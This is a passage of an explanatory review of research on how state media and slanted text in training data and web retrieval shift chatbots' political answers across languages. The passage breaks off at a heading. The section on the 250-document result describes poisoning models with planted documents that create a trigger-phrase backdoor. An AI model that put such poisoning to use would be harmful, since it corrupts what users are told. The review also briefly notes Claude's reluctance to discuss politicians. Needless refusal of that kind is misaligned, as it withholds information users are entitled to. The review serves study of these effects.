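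The researchers sampled documents from the training data and had a language model label each one as supporting or opposing a policy. They scored a corpus by subtracting the number of opposing documents from the number of supporting ones and dividing by the total of the two, so a corpus with 75 supporting documents and 25 opposing ones would score 0.5. They tested the models on 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries. They put each statement to a model 2,160 times, varying the wording and instructions, and recorded how consistently it agreed or disagreed.

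The average correlation between the models' scores and those of their training data was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. That average covers seven model-dataset pairs, five of which involve versions of OLMo 3. Pythia's correlation was only 0.66 and not statistically significant, partly because it gave many invalid answers. Each correlation is based on just eight points, one per issue.

Before post-training, the stances of OLMo 3's raw model already correlated at 0.91 or 0.92 with those in its pretraining data. The correlation rose to 0.96 after the first stage of post-training. The data for that stage had a smaller share of political material, but that material leaned further left. Post-training therefore seems to have strengthened stances that the raw model already had.

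Ceron and colleagues point out that a high correlation doesn't show that changing the data would change the model. The pretraining datasets are also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between them, so a model's stances would probably match a dataset it had never seen almost as well as the one it was trained on. The study therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if one government's news took up a larger share of the data.

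It also measured support for policies, not whether the documents were true. A document arguing for stricter migration rules would count the same whether its figures were accurate or invented.

### Harmless examples with wide effects

Slanted text on one subject may affect a model's answers on others. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), by Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, trained some models on left-leaning answers to 200 dry economics questions and others on right-leaning answers. The models then expressed left-wing or right-wing views on subjects far from economics.

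The researchers found similar effects with other material, including answers that expressed a preference for country music. Training on these answers changed the model's politics, even though a fact-checker would have found nothing in them to correct, because a musical preference is neither true nor false. The researchers also tried examples that a company might use, such as replies from a human resources department.

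A likely explanation is that people who hold one opinion often hold certain others, and a model learns from pretraining which ones go together. Training it to express one opinion may then bring out the rest. Graham and colleagues do not establish the cause. When they put the same examples in the prompt instead of training the model on them, its answers shifted in the same direction, but less. Mixing an equal amount of generic data into the training data did not remove the effect.

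The direction of such changes can be hard to predict. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) trained one copy of a model to prefer teams from the American coasts and another to prefer southern teams. The researchers expected the coastal copy to become more liberal and the southern one more conservative. The models' ratings on nine political questions did change, but the researchers found no clear reason for these particular changes.

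If state news has effects like these, reports about a bridge in Crimea might change what a model says about NATO, and an audit limited to questions about Crimea would miss the change. But both experiments trained models directly on the kind of answer they were meant to give. News articles in a pretraining corpus shape a model's answers to users less directly, so their effects may well spread less to other topics.

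### How false claims compare

False claims are easier to study than slanted ones because the researcher knows the right answer. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) continued the pretraining of four Qwen2.5 models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, on statements about 52 well-known subjects. Some statements gave the true answer and others gave a plausible false one, such as that Marseille is the capital of France. The researchers varied the proportion of false statements and checked which answer the models gave.

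| False share of the statements | Responses giving the false answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | More than 55% |

The paper's abstract gives the "over 55%" figure for the whole range from 50 to 100 per cent false statements, but the detailed results put it at about 30 per cent when half the statements were false. The proportion of unclear answers stayed fairly steady, so the models mostly moved from the true answer to the false one. The change was often sudden, and when all the statements were false it appeared after about 1,000 training steps.

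These percentages are shares of the statements about the tested facts, so they are more like state text's share of a topic than its share of a whole corpus. At 10 per cent, the true statements largely counteracted the false ones. Slanted text may be harder to counteract. "The capital of France is Paris" directly contradicts the claim about Marseille, but a report that soldiers were present doesn't contradict the official count of 97 per cent. The model can learn both and still mention only one. How often it mentions the soldiers would depend on how often its sources mention them together with the vote.

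In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) came closer to separating wording from facts. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 with deliberately lighting fires.

The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model on the misleading posts, then asked it for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. Fifteen of its 36 answers included a claim of arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Thirteen of the 15 were responses to prompts that didn't mention arson. Only seven included the figure of 183, so a search for that number would have missed more than half of them.

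They then wrote new passages that varied the number and the wording separately. Each version of the passages produced 12 answers.

| Wording of the passages | Answers asserting arson arrests, with the number 24 | With the number 183 |
|---|---|---|
| Charged over alleged deliberate fires | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Arrested for arson | 7 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

The wording produced the arson story almost as often with the correct number as with the inflated one. One answer gave the correct number, 24, but said these people had been "arrested for arson". This is good evidence that a model can learn a phrase's implications separately from the figure next to it. However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of slant. Tian and Rizoiu treat the arrest wording as a misstatement of what police reported, so the passages differ in accuracy as well as emphasis. The experiment also covers only one story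 and one model, with three training runs per version.

In their other experiment, the measured effect of training depended on the test. They trained eight models to give false capitals for countries and then used the models' yes-or-no answers to pick capitals in a game. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital at least 95.8 per cent of the time. In the game, false choices were only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more common than with models trained on true statements. Some models did the reverse, giving the correct capital when asked directly but leading the game to the false one. A model trained on slanted news might likewise say that there were soldiers in Crimea when asked, but leave them out of a briefing on the referendum.

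A developer can try to correct a false capital by training the model on the true one, although that didn't always restore performance in the game. Accurate but slanted text contains no false statement to replace, so the developer would have to add the missing context to the training data often enough for the model to include it unprompted.

### What the 250-document result means

News reports and websites often cite 250 documents, a much smaller number than Waight and colleagues' 6,400 examples. The figure comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), who found that 250 planted documents could change the behaviour of models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, but that 100 were not enough. The attack worked equally well on the smallest and largest models, even though the largest trained on far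 more text and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of its training tokens, compared with 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's.

The documents created a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger phrase, rather than changing any opinion. The model produced gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. Such a phrase is rare in ordinary text, so the model learns what follows it almost entirely from the planted documents. An article about Crimea is one of a huge number on the subject, and the others can limit its effect. Churina and colleagues found that false statements had little effect when true ones outnumbered them nine to one.

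250 articles probably won't change what a model says about a well-covered dispute. They might change what it says about an obscure border village or a minor official, if the topic is a data void, meaning that few reliable sources cover it. The 250 articles could then be most of what the model has to learn from. No one seems to have tested this with accurate news.

The finding that the number of documents matters more than their share of the corpus may still apply to slant. In Graf and colleagues' experiment, larger models also trained on more text, so at the lowest dose the number of planted tokens rose from about 26,000 for the smallest model to about 520,000 for the largest. The shift before post-training rose from 3.0 points to 11.2 between the same two models. At the highest dose, where even the smallest model trained on millions of planted tokens, model size made little difference. A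 developer therefore can't assume that a larger corpus will weaken the effect of a state's articles.

### A test of slant alone

No published experiment appears to have varied the slant of training text while keeping its accuracy the same, though several come close. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) changed how framing affects a model, but it measured whether the model accepted false claims. Li and colleagues tested what happens when a model retrieves state media articles, not when it trains on them.

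Researchers could build such a test from Waight and colleagues' scripted articles. They would select articles whose statements they could verify, then have editors write a fairer version of each, with neutral wording and any important missing facts. The two versions should be equally long, and the fairer ones should reuse sentences as often as the originals do, so that repetition couldn't explain the result. Human editors would be safer than software, since Li and colleagues' software left loaded verbs in place.

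The researchers would then train one copy of a model on each version, mixing the articles into other text instead of adding them at the end, and give both copies the same post-training. They could ask each copy for short briefings and count how often it mentioned the facts the state had left out. If both copies mentioned those facts equally often and described events in similar terms, the larger effect of scripted news would probably come from its subjects, repetition or false claims. Accurate but slanted articles would then be less of a worry in training than they seem.

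## Why answers differ by language

When Waight and colleagues gave an open model extra training on Chinese state news, its answers changed more in Chinese than in English, which suggests that a model relies mostly on text in the language of the question. If commercial models also learned from Chinese state news, their answers should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. People outside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic cannot run training experiments on the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, but they can test this prediction by asking a chatbot the same question in both languages and comparing the answers.

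The researchers asked, among other things, whether the National People's Congress, China's parliament, is a "rubber stamp". Journalists writing in English often call it that, while Chinese newspapers call it the highest organ of state power, as China's constitution does. A model trained on both would probably describe the congress more respectfully in Chinese than in English. But patriotic bloggers, censors, a clumsy translation or the developer's own choices could produce the same difference, so the difference alone doesn't show that state news caused it.

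Almost all of the evidence concerns how favourable answers are or which side they take, not whether they are true.

### China in Chinese and English

In a preregistered test, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 70 questions about China and 191 about other countries, once in each language. They translated every answer into the other language so that raters could compare both answers in the same language without being told which was originally in Chinese. Nine research assistants fluent in Chinese chose the answer that was more positive about its subject. For questions about China, an average of 75.3 per cent of them chose the answer to the Chinese-language question. For the other questions, the figure was 52.8 per cent, close to chance.

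That 52.8 per cent seems to be an average of opposite results. Most raters preferred the Chinese-prompted answer for some of these questions and the English-prompted answer for others. Language therefore affected answers about other countries too, but in no consistent direction.

The researchers also had LLM judges compare four models' answers to 828 questions about six countries. For questions about China, the judges found the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable in 68.8 per cent of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6 per cent for GPT-3.5, 84.0 per cent for GPT-4o and 88.2 per cent for Claude Opus. These figures don't show how large the differences were.

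The gap was wider in the larger model from each company, although GPT-4o was also newer than GPT-3.5. Graf and colleagues found that post-training left less of a planted preference in larger models, but all the models they tested were far smaller than the ones compared here.

Ordinary users may not ask chatbots whether Xi Jinping is a dictator. Waight and colleagues therefore searched WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and took 822 Chinese prompts that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party. They took another 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer websites. The models again answered more favourably in Chinese.

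Political slant might also reach people who aren't asking for a political opinion. In a sample of 98 WildChat conversations that opened with Chinese politics, 46 users wanted ChatGPT to write something, often a school essay or a work document, while 29 wanted information or an opinion. About 1.7 per cent of all the Chinese conversations in WildChat concerned Chinese politics. WildChat's users agreed to share their chats in return for free access, so they may not be typical.

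The original tests used models from 2023 and 2024. *Model Audit*, a page on the project's website, repeats the comparison with the newest models available when the paper came out in May 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4. Every commercial model tested was more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese. The gap has persisted across several generations of models and also appears in models from Google and xAI, which the original comparison didn't include.

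### Press freedom in 37 countries

If state control of the media causes the gap, it should also appear in other countries with controlled media but not in those with a free press. Waight and colleagues tested this in 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of their national language's speakers. This threshold makes it easier to link a language's text to one government, but it excludes widely shared languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Russian.

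The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet 4,941 questions, about 134 per country, in English and in the national language. They compared the results with each country's score on the Reporters Without Borders World Press Freedom Index. In countries with less press freedom, such as Turkmenistan and Vietnam, the models tended to be more favourable in the national language than in English. In the freest countries, such as Norway and Estonia, the Claude models showed little difference between languages, and the GPT models were somewhat less favourable in the national language.

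The pattern was much weaker for questions about individual leaders. The researchers attribute this to Claude's reluctance to discuss politicians. Another possible reason is that about half of the leaders were opposition figures, whom state media have little reason to praise.

The study covered only 37 countries, and having thousands of questions doesn't make up for that. The researchers partly accounted for this by treating all the questions about a country as related when they calculated the margins of error, and the differences between groups of countries remained. Countries without a free press also differ from Norway in many other ways.

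The index is also a loose measure of state control, since it covers journalists' safety and press economics too. India and Pakistan are in its worst category, though both have many private news outlets. The researchers therefore tried five other measures from V-Dem, a database on democracy, including how often a government blocks political content online. The results were similar, except that a government's technical capacity to censor the internet was a weaker predictor. Haiti, for example, has limited press freedom even though its government has little capacity to censor.

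Waight and colleagues say they have replicated the 37-country result with newer models too.

### Taking sides in disputes

Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models which side they took on 24 political issues, including several territorial disputes. They then asked again in other ways, including in a relevant local language, to see whether the models changed position. Only 18 of the issues had such a language, and only seven of the models could answer in those languages. The table compares the methods for those seven models.

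| Change to the question | Cases tested | Changes of position |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in a local language | 126 | 30 (24%) |
| Adding an argument against the model's position | 168 | 27 (16%) |
| Adding arguments for both sides | 168 | 25 (15%) |
| Reversing the wording of the question | 168 | 15 (9%) |

Changing the language had the largest effect, but the comparison is slightly biased in favour of language. When a dispute involved two languages, the researchers counted a change if the model switched sides in either one, so the model had two chances to switch.

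For seven of the issues, the researchers could compare answers in the languages of the two sides. The models switched sides between the two languages in 18 of 49 cases (36.7 per cent). GPT-4o-mini, for instance, favoured Greece in the Aegean islands dispute when asked in Greek and Turkey when asked in Turkish. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, because the researchers used a setting that makes answers vary, and models sometimes switched sides between two English versions of a question.

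The models' answers about Ukraine were much more consistent. Six of the seven models identified Crimea as Ukrainian under every method, and all seven gave answers that supported Ukraine over the 2022 invasion. Perhaps so much has been written about the war that no single language's text dominates, or perhaps developers paid special attention to the topic in post-training.

A model can take the same position in two languages and still slant its answers. For example, it could name Ukraine as Crimea's owner in both Russian and English but mention the soldiers at the referendum only in English. Alali and colleagues recorded which side a model took, so their test would miss that difference.

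### What else could explain the gap

Waight and colleagues' checks address translation and bias in the LLM judge fairly well. They are less convincing on national sentiment, and they leave the roles of censorship and post-training largely unresolved.

Translation can make praise sound warmer or criticism milder, so the researchers had the judges assess each pair of answers twice, once in each language, and averaged the results. In the 37-country study, they also used questions about the United States and China as a control. If certain languages or the translation made answers warmer, answers about these two countries should have followed the same pattern. They generally didn't, although models were somewhat more favourable to China in the languages of countries with less press freedom.

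The questions themselves are hard to translate. Chinese officials use the word "democracy" for their own one-party system, so "Is China a democracy?" may mean different things in Chinese and English. Some of the difference in answers could come from the model answering a slightly different question in each language. But the official meaning is common in Chinese text partly because the state keeps using it, so the effect of translation is hard to separate from the influence of state media.

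GPT-4o judged the OpenAI models' answers and Claude Opus judged the Anthropic models' answers, so each judge might have shared the biases of the models it assessed. When GPT-4o judged the Claude answers, the 37-country results were very similar. For the six-country test, the researchers also used a sample of human ratings to correct for the judge's errors, and this barely changed the estimates. The nine human raters had already found the gap without any LLM judge.

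The 37-country study has no such human ratings. Its pattern was also weaker for the Claude models when the judge scored the answers in the national language instead of English. A judge trained on the same newspapers might rate their tone as normal, in which case the study would understate the gap.

**National sentiment.** People who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English, whatever the state publishes. This probably explains part of the difference in answers. In the training experiment, even ordinary Chinese web pages made the model's answers more favourable to China.

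Patriotism doesn't explain everything, because answers about Norway were not more favourable in Norwegian. Answers to Chinese prompts were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea, in 53.5 to 77.8 per cent of comparisons, with no clear preference for the United States or Britain. Pride in China doesn't easily explain the more favourable answers about North Korea. Chinese state media, which often defend friendly governments, are a more likely source.

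Nationalism may still be stronger where the press is less free. Decades of state news also influence what people sincerely believe and write, so some of the seemingly ordinary sentiment in Chinese text may be an indirect effect of state media.

Censorship can increase state media's share of the text in a language without the state publishing more. Suppose a language has ten articles about its country's parliament, six from state media and four critical ones. If censors delete the critical articles, state media's share rises from 60 to 100 per cent. Waight and colleagues count both censorship and state-written news as media control, so their broad conclusion holds either way. But the gap between languages can't show how much each contributes, and filters can deal only with the state-written news.

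Comparing answers in the two Chinese scripts might help separate the effect of the language from the effect of mainland text. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) was designed to compare answers in simplified characters, which mainland China uses, with answers in traditional characters and in English. Traditional characters are standard in Taiwan, where writers can criticise Beijing freely. If answers in traditional characters were much less favourable to Beijing than those in simplified characters, ordinary features of the Chinese language couldn't be the main cause of the difference. The comparison would probably understate the effect of mainland text, though, because training on simplified Chinese also changed the open model's answers in traditional Chinese.

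The training experiment suggested that post-training a model mostly in English may leave more slant in its answers in other languages. A wide gap between languages in a commercial model may therefore come partly from limited post-training in one of them and partly from the training data.

Weak post-training is unlikely to explain the 37-country pattern by itself. Icelandic and Estonian have few speakers and probably get little attention from developers, but Iceland and Estonia have a relatively free press, and in such countries the models' answers were generally no more favorable in the national language. Vietnamese and Turkish have far more speakers, but Vietnam and Turkey have less press freedom. Companies don't publish how they divide post-training between languages, so outsiders can't check this properly.

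Developers' choices can matter more than the language of the question. Waight and colleagues compared GPT-4o with DeepSeek-R1, which was developed by a Chinese company subject to Chinese regulation. DeepSeek-R1 gave the answer more favourable to China on 99 per cent of the questions, in both English and Chinese. The comparison can't show whether the difference arose in pretraining or post-training.

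One of the paper's peer reviewers called the language gap "largely anticipated", since models are known to inherit biases from their training data. The researchers replied that post-training in English might have evened out the answers in Chinese, because a model uses many of the same weights for every language. The size of the gap in commercial models is therefore informative, even if its direction was expected.

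### Is a gap between languages a fault?

Most of these tests compare answers with those in English, but English text is slanted too. A gap could mean that the Chinese answer is too favorable to China, that the English one is too critical, or both. Waight and colleagues repeated part of the 37-country study with Spanish and Chinese in place of English. The pattern held, except for Claude Sonnet when they used Chinese. The English answers alone therefore probably didn't produce the pattern, but this doesn't show that any of the three languages is neutral.

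A smaller study by the same researchers shows how far English-language, and especially American, information can spread. They asked three models, in the main languages of 59 countries, at what age children should receive particular vaccines. Where a country's official advice differed from American advice, the models gave the American age between 50.8 and 68.8 per cent of the time. They were more likely to follow local advice if most of the language's speakers lived in that country, but the researchers estimate that GPT-4o would give the local age only 16.8 per cent of the time even for a country with 98 per cent of its language's speakers.

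This study is unusual because each answer has an official source to check against. The American schedule is accurate for American children but can be wrong for a child elsewhere, so the models' answers should have differed more between languages than they did. The same problem applies to tax rules, school admissions and anything else that depends on where the user lives.

A chatbot can reasonably give a reader in Madrid more background on the Crimean referendum than a reader in Kyiv, but it should tell both that soldiers were present. In the Aegean dispute, telling Greeks that Greece is right and Turks that Turkey is right hides the opposing case from the people most likely to have heard only their own side. Explaining both countries' claims would be better in either language.

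A small gap between languages also doesn't show that a chatbot is fair. A company could translate every question into English, answer it and translate the answer back. Waight and colleagues point out that this would remove a visible symptom of powerful institutions' influence but not the influence itself. Chinese users would then get whatever slant the English answers had. A model can also be equally one-sided in both languages, as DeepSeek-R1's answers about China suggest, and comparing its Chinese and English answers could miss that.

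## What happens when a model retrieves slanted sources

When a chatbot searches the web to answer a question about Crimea, its answer depends partly on which reports it finds, and slant can enter at every step.

The chatbot's software first turns the question into a search. A question in Russian will probably produce a search in Russian. Li and colleagues cite earlier studies in which retrieval systems favoured documents in the language of the question or in widely used languages. The user's wording also affects the results, so a search for Crimea's "reunification" is likely to find pages that use that word, many of them pro-Russian.

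A search engine then ranks the documents. One common method converts the search and every document into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and puts the closest matches at the top. This favours documents on the right subject, whichever side they take. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Factual Yet One-Sided* that every document can be highly relevant and still cover only one side of an issue.

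A chatbot's sources can also be slanted because it can't open some news sites. *The limits of Claude's web access* (Saxton, 2026) describes two days of small, informal tests with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in September 2026. A blocklist maintained by Anthropic kept the tool from fetching pages from the BBC and The Economist. Its search function rejected The Guardian, and CNN's server refused Claude but sent a normal page in response to an ordinary request. The tests covered only one tool, and such rules change often. But state news agencies want foreign readers and rarely shut them out. If a chatbot can open TASS but not the BBC, the news available to it leans towards TASS, even if the ranking is fair.

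The model then condenses the pages it receives into a few paragraphs, leaving out most of what they contain. It could read about the soldiers in Crimea and still write something like the referendum reply.

The sources a chatbot lists may not match the pages it read. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) measures an "attribution gap", the difference between the number of relevant pages a model visits and the number it cites. A page that the model read but didn't cite may still have influenced the answer's wording or emphasis, and the user can't tell. A model may also cite pages it didn't read. Among citations by GPT-4o models, 7 per cent led to pages that weren't in the models' search logs, either because the logs were incomplete or because the models were citing from memory.

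### Retrieving news from the countries in a dispute

Li and colleagues tested how retrieving state media affects answers about territory. They used BorderLines, a set of 720 questions about 251 disputed territories. Each question asks which claimant a territory belongs to and appears in the claimants' languages and in English.

Four models answered the questions: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Cohere's Command-R and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They answered first without documents, then with Wikipedia articles, and then with articles from the researchers' state media collection. Some of the state media articles were in English, which the researchers treat as aimed at foreigners, and others were in national languages for readers at home. For a question in Russian, for example, the models could retrieve articles only from Russian outlets in one version of the test and from all the claimants' outlets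 in the other.

The researchers calculated three scores:

- **Agreement with Wikipedia** is how often a model's English answer names the same country as Wikipedia. The researchers call this factuality.
- **Consistency** is how often answers about the same territory in two different languages name the same country.
- **The language gap** compares answers in the language of the country that controls the territory with answers in the other claimants' languages. If the former match Wikipedia 80 per cent of the time and the latter 40 per cent, the difference is as large as the lower figure, so the gap is 100 per cent.

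The table shows how retrieval changed agreement with Wikipedia. A setting is one combination of model, source and choice of outlets.

| Retrieved documents | Settings | Agreement rose | Little change | Agreement fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| State media | 16 | 2 | 6 | 8 |

The Wikipedia result is nearly circular because the models read the same encyclopedia that supplied the answer key. The state media result is more informative, but it doesn't show that the answers became false. Russia governs Crimea, while most governments that have taken a position regard it as Ukrainian, and an answer that can name only one country has to leave out one of those facts. The experiment therefore measures which side an answer takes. The researchers didn't check whether the articles were true, so accurate articles could have caused some of the change.

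The language gap was widest when models retrieved only one country's English-language articles. For Llama and Command-R it exceeded 100 per cent, so answers in the controlling country's language matched Wikipedia more than twice as often as answers in the other claimants' languages. Writers may argue a government's case harder in articles for foreigners, since most of its citizens already accept it. English text may also sway the models more easily. Li and colleagues think both explanations are likely but didn't measure them separately.

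Pooling all the claimants' outlets made answers more consistent and narrowed the language gap for every model and both kinds of state media. Some of this is to be expected, because questions in every language now drew on the same articles. But pooling also produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia. The researchers suggest that the mix of opinions drew the models away from Wikipedia's answer. Lopsided pools are another possible explanation. The collection has far more English articles from Russian outlets than from Ukrainian ones, so a search of the combined pool could return mostly Russian reports. The models' answers would then agree across languages because they reflected the Russian position.

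All four models date from 2024. The researchers chose them to allow comparison with an earlier study and haven't yet repeated the test with newer ones. Current chatbots can also run several searches before they answer, so these effects may be larger or smaller for them.

### True documents and one-sided answers

Yang and colleagues come closer to isolating slant. They added factually grounded but one-sided documents to a collection on 210 controversial questions, then had people check a sample of the additions. An LLM judge scored each answer as +1 if it supported the proposition, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was neutral.

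All four models tested shifted their answers towards the favoured side when the added documents made up an average of 18.9 per cent of those on a topic. Smaller shares produced smaller shifts. A share of 18.9 per cent is plausible, since official wording reached similar levels among Chinese training documents on some political subjects.

The researchers also tested a remedy in which software sorted the documents by stance before the model saw them. The software passed on two in favour, two against and one neutral, with an instruction to avoid bias. This brought the average score 0.106 to 0.350 closer to zero, on a scale from −1 to +1. With the fewest added documents, the improvement could have been due to chance.

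An average near zero doesn't rule out one-sided answers, since 105 answers in favour and 105 against would also average zero. The fixed quota suits the questions the researchers chose, where evidence supports more than one position. It can't include a position that nobody has published, and it would work badly for a question such as whether Russian soldiers were in Crimea before the referendum, where two of the five documents might have to be denials.

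A model can also give a slanted answer when its sources are balanced. In *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) asked models 1,907 questions. With each question, they supplied three articles about the same American political event, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Any one of the three articles was enough to answer the question.

To trace which facts from the articles reached the models' answers, the researchers first had a model answer each question from one article at a time and split those answers into about 71,400 facts. Their software marked about 5,200 of these that came from only one side and might sway a reader. When the models answered from all three articles at once, they repeated more of the marked facts from some sides than from others.

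Four methods of reducing bias worked mostly by shortening answers, which also removed useful facts. Six newer and larger models were no less biased, although the most favoured side changed between generations. If this also holds for state news, giving a chatbot both Russian and Ukrainian reports wouldn't ensure that it used them evenly.

This evidence is unusually relevant because it concerns selection rather than falsehood, but it comes from American party politics. The labels are also uncertain. People asked to judge whether a fact was slanted agreed with each other only moderately, and the software's agreement with their combined judgment scored 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

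### Does the name of the source matter?

Models respond to who published a document as well as what it contains. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models pairs of news stories that had the same meaning but carried different outlets' names, and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. The larger models had strong and fairly similar preferences.

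The researchers then had the models choose between left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles on 3,855 real events. Most models preferred left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the choices shifted noticeably, and the models chose right-leaning articles more often under a left-leaning or centrist outlet's name. Telling the models not to favour any outlet had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference.

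Publishing in bulk may not be enough to make models rank a source highly. In the training collections that Khan and colleagues searched, Fox News appeared alongside the phrase "journalistic standards" more often than CNN and the BBC did, but the models ranked Fox News low and the other two high.

A model also has to recognise the outlet. GPT-4.1-Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80 per cent of the time when shown its name, but only 53 per cent when shown its X handle. A model that discounts articles from RT might therefore discount the same article less when it appears on a Pravda site.

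The study measured only which article a model picks. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested the models' answers, using invented people, places and organisations so that the models couldn't already know the facts. The researchers gave 13 open models 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts, such as two dates of birth for the same person, and attributed each version to a government agency, a newspaper, a private individual or a social media user. The models generally favoured government agencies most, followed by newspapers. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual.

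Repetition reversed this order. When the social media version appeared twice and the government version once, every model switched to the social media version, even if both copies came from the same account. When the researchers included that version only once but named two accounts as its source, the models kept choosing the government version. Repeated text therefore had more influence than the number of sources behind it. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Further training of one small model reduced the effect by up to 79.2 per cent.

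State news could benefit on both counts, since its source is often a government and many outlets may print the same copy. An article that appears in five newspapers could take up five places in a chatbot's search results. The preference for government sources is reasonable when a civil registry supplies a date of birth, but less reasonable when a defence ministry reports on a war it is fighting.

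These facts contradict each other, so the experiment is closer to a test of false claims than of slant. An article about voters celebrating in Crimea doesn't contradict one about soldiers, so a model may not detect a conflict. Neither study tested whether labelling an outlet as state-controlled would make a model's answers more cautious.

### When only one side has written anything

A model can compare sources only if its search finds several. In a data void, where reliable sources are scarce, a search returns mainly what an interested party has published. Data voids can form around obscure places and people, and around claims too new for anyone to have investigated. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* argues that such gaps, rather than deliberate manipulation, can explain why chatbots sometimes refer to Kremlin-linked sites.

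The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote but mainstream outlets barely cover. The Index is a British non-profit that rates the disinformation risk of news sites. Each model gave 128 answers to questions about contested or false claims.

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
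|---|---|---|
| Answers that repeated the claim | 70% | 71% |
| Of those, presented it as true | 28% | 48% |
| Of those, flagged or contradicted it | 60% | 20% |
| Of those, passed no judgement (the remainder) | 12% | 32% |

The 70 per cent figure includes answers that mention a claim in order to cast doubt on it. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20 per cent of all 128 answers, and Mistral in about 34 per cent. The organisation deliberately chose subjects that lacked reliable reporting, so these figures don't measure how often ordinary users see such claims.

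One question was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine's Dnipropetrovsk region. According to the study, it had not. In one answer, Mistral said Russia had taken the village, citing the Russian defence ministry without any caveat. Claude attributed the claim to the ministry and added that every report it had found came from Russian state media, with no independent confirmation.

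Mistral answered this question eight times, and its answers ranged from finding no evidence that Russia had taken the village to stating as fact that it had. Two people who ask the same chatbot the same question on the same day could therefore reach opposite conclusions.

The study mostly concerns false claims, but the Volnoye case also shows how a true sentence can mislead even when it names its source. "Russia's defence ministry says its troops have taken Volnoye" would pass a fact-check, because the ministry did say so. Most readers would still conclude that Russia held the village unless the answer added, as Claude's did, that no one else had confirmed it.

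Claude retrieved more Russian state-aligned and sanctioned sites than Mistral but used fewer state-linked sites in its answers. One of Claude's two web search methods produced no citations, so the researchers had to infer its sources from the text of the answers. Mistral always gave citations, and the researchers never saw it retrieve TASS, RT or Sputnik. Yet Mistral more often presented the claims as fact, so an audit that only counted visits to state outlets would have wrongly ranked Claude as the more likely to do so.

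### Blocking a list of sites

One possible remedy is an exclusion list, which stops a chatbot from retrieving pages from named websites. The Global Disinformation Index tested a list of 191 sites on Claude by comparing 34 answers given without the list with 34 matching answers given with it. Listed sites appeared in the search results for 30 of the answers given without the list and for only one of those given with it.

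But the list had no measurable effect on whether the answers agreed with the claims. The study reports the result as "10 vs. 13 of 34" without labeling the numbers. It gives the unblocked condition first in the search results just before this, so probably 10 answers agreed with the claim without the list and 13 with it. That difference is far too small to suggest that blocking increased agreement. The test was also too small to rule out a useful benefit, since even a fall from 10 to 5 could easily have been chance.

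If the list has little effect, one reason could be that the claims also appear elsewhere, as official wording did in the Chinese training corpus. A list of web addresses can't catch a ministry's statement once an ordinary news site has quoted it.

The study's publisher, the Global Disinformation Index, has an interest in the outcome. It describes its Dynamic Exclusion List, a regularly updated list of high-risk news sites and apps, as its "core output". According to the organisation's slides (Global Disinformation Index, 2022), it shared the list with advertising technology licensees and also meant it for search engines, which could use it to rank sites lower. The study calls exclusion lists a partial solution, although its own test found no effect on the answers. To its credit, the organisation published this result even though it does little to help sell such a list.

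People also disagree about who belongs on a list. Washington Examiner's *Disinformation Inc* calls the organisation's list secretive and quotes a former State Department official who says such ratings have crippled alternative news outlets by cutting their advertising income. A list limited to state-run sites should cause fewer disputes, but a company that blocked State Media Monitor's strictest category would still lose Voice of America as well as RT.

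Blocking sources discards true reports and also hides the evidence of what a government is saying. Claude could warn readers about Volnoye because it had read the Russian reports and noticed that they all traced back to one ministry. If a blocklist had hidden those reports but left a news site that repeated the claim without naming the ministry, Claude would have had less reason to doubt the claim.

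## What audits of public chatbots have found

The Global Disinformation Index deliberately asked about subjects that reliable outlets had barely covered, which helps to explain its high rates. Other auditors have asked chatbots a wider range of questions, mostly about Russia's war in Ukraine, and their results vary widely. A company reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated false stories a third of the time, while academics who ran a similar test seven weeks later found a rate of 5 per cent. Nearly all of these auditors counted false claims, known Kremlin narratives or links to Russian sites, so their results are only indirect evidence about accurate but slanted answers.

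### Repeating false stories

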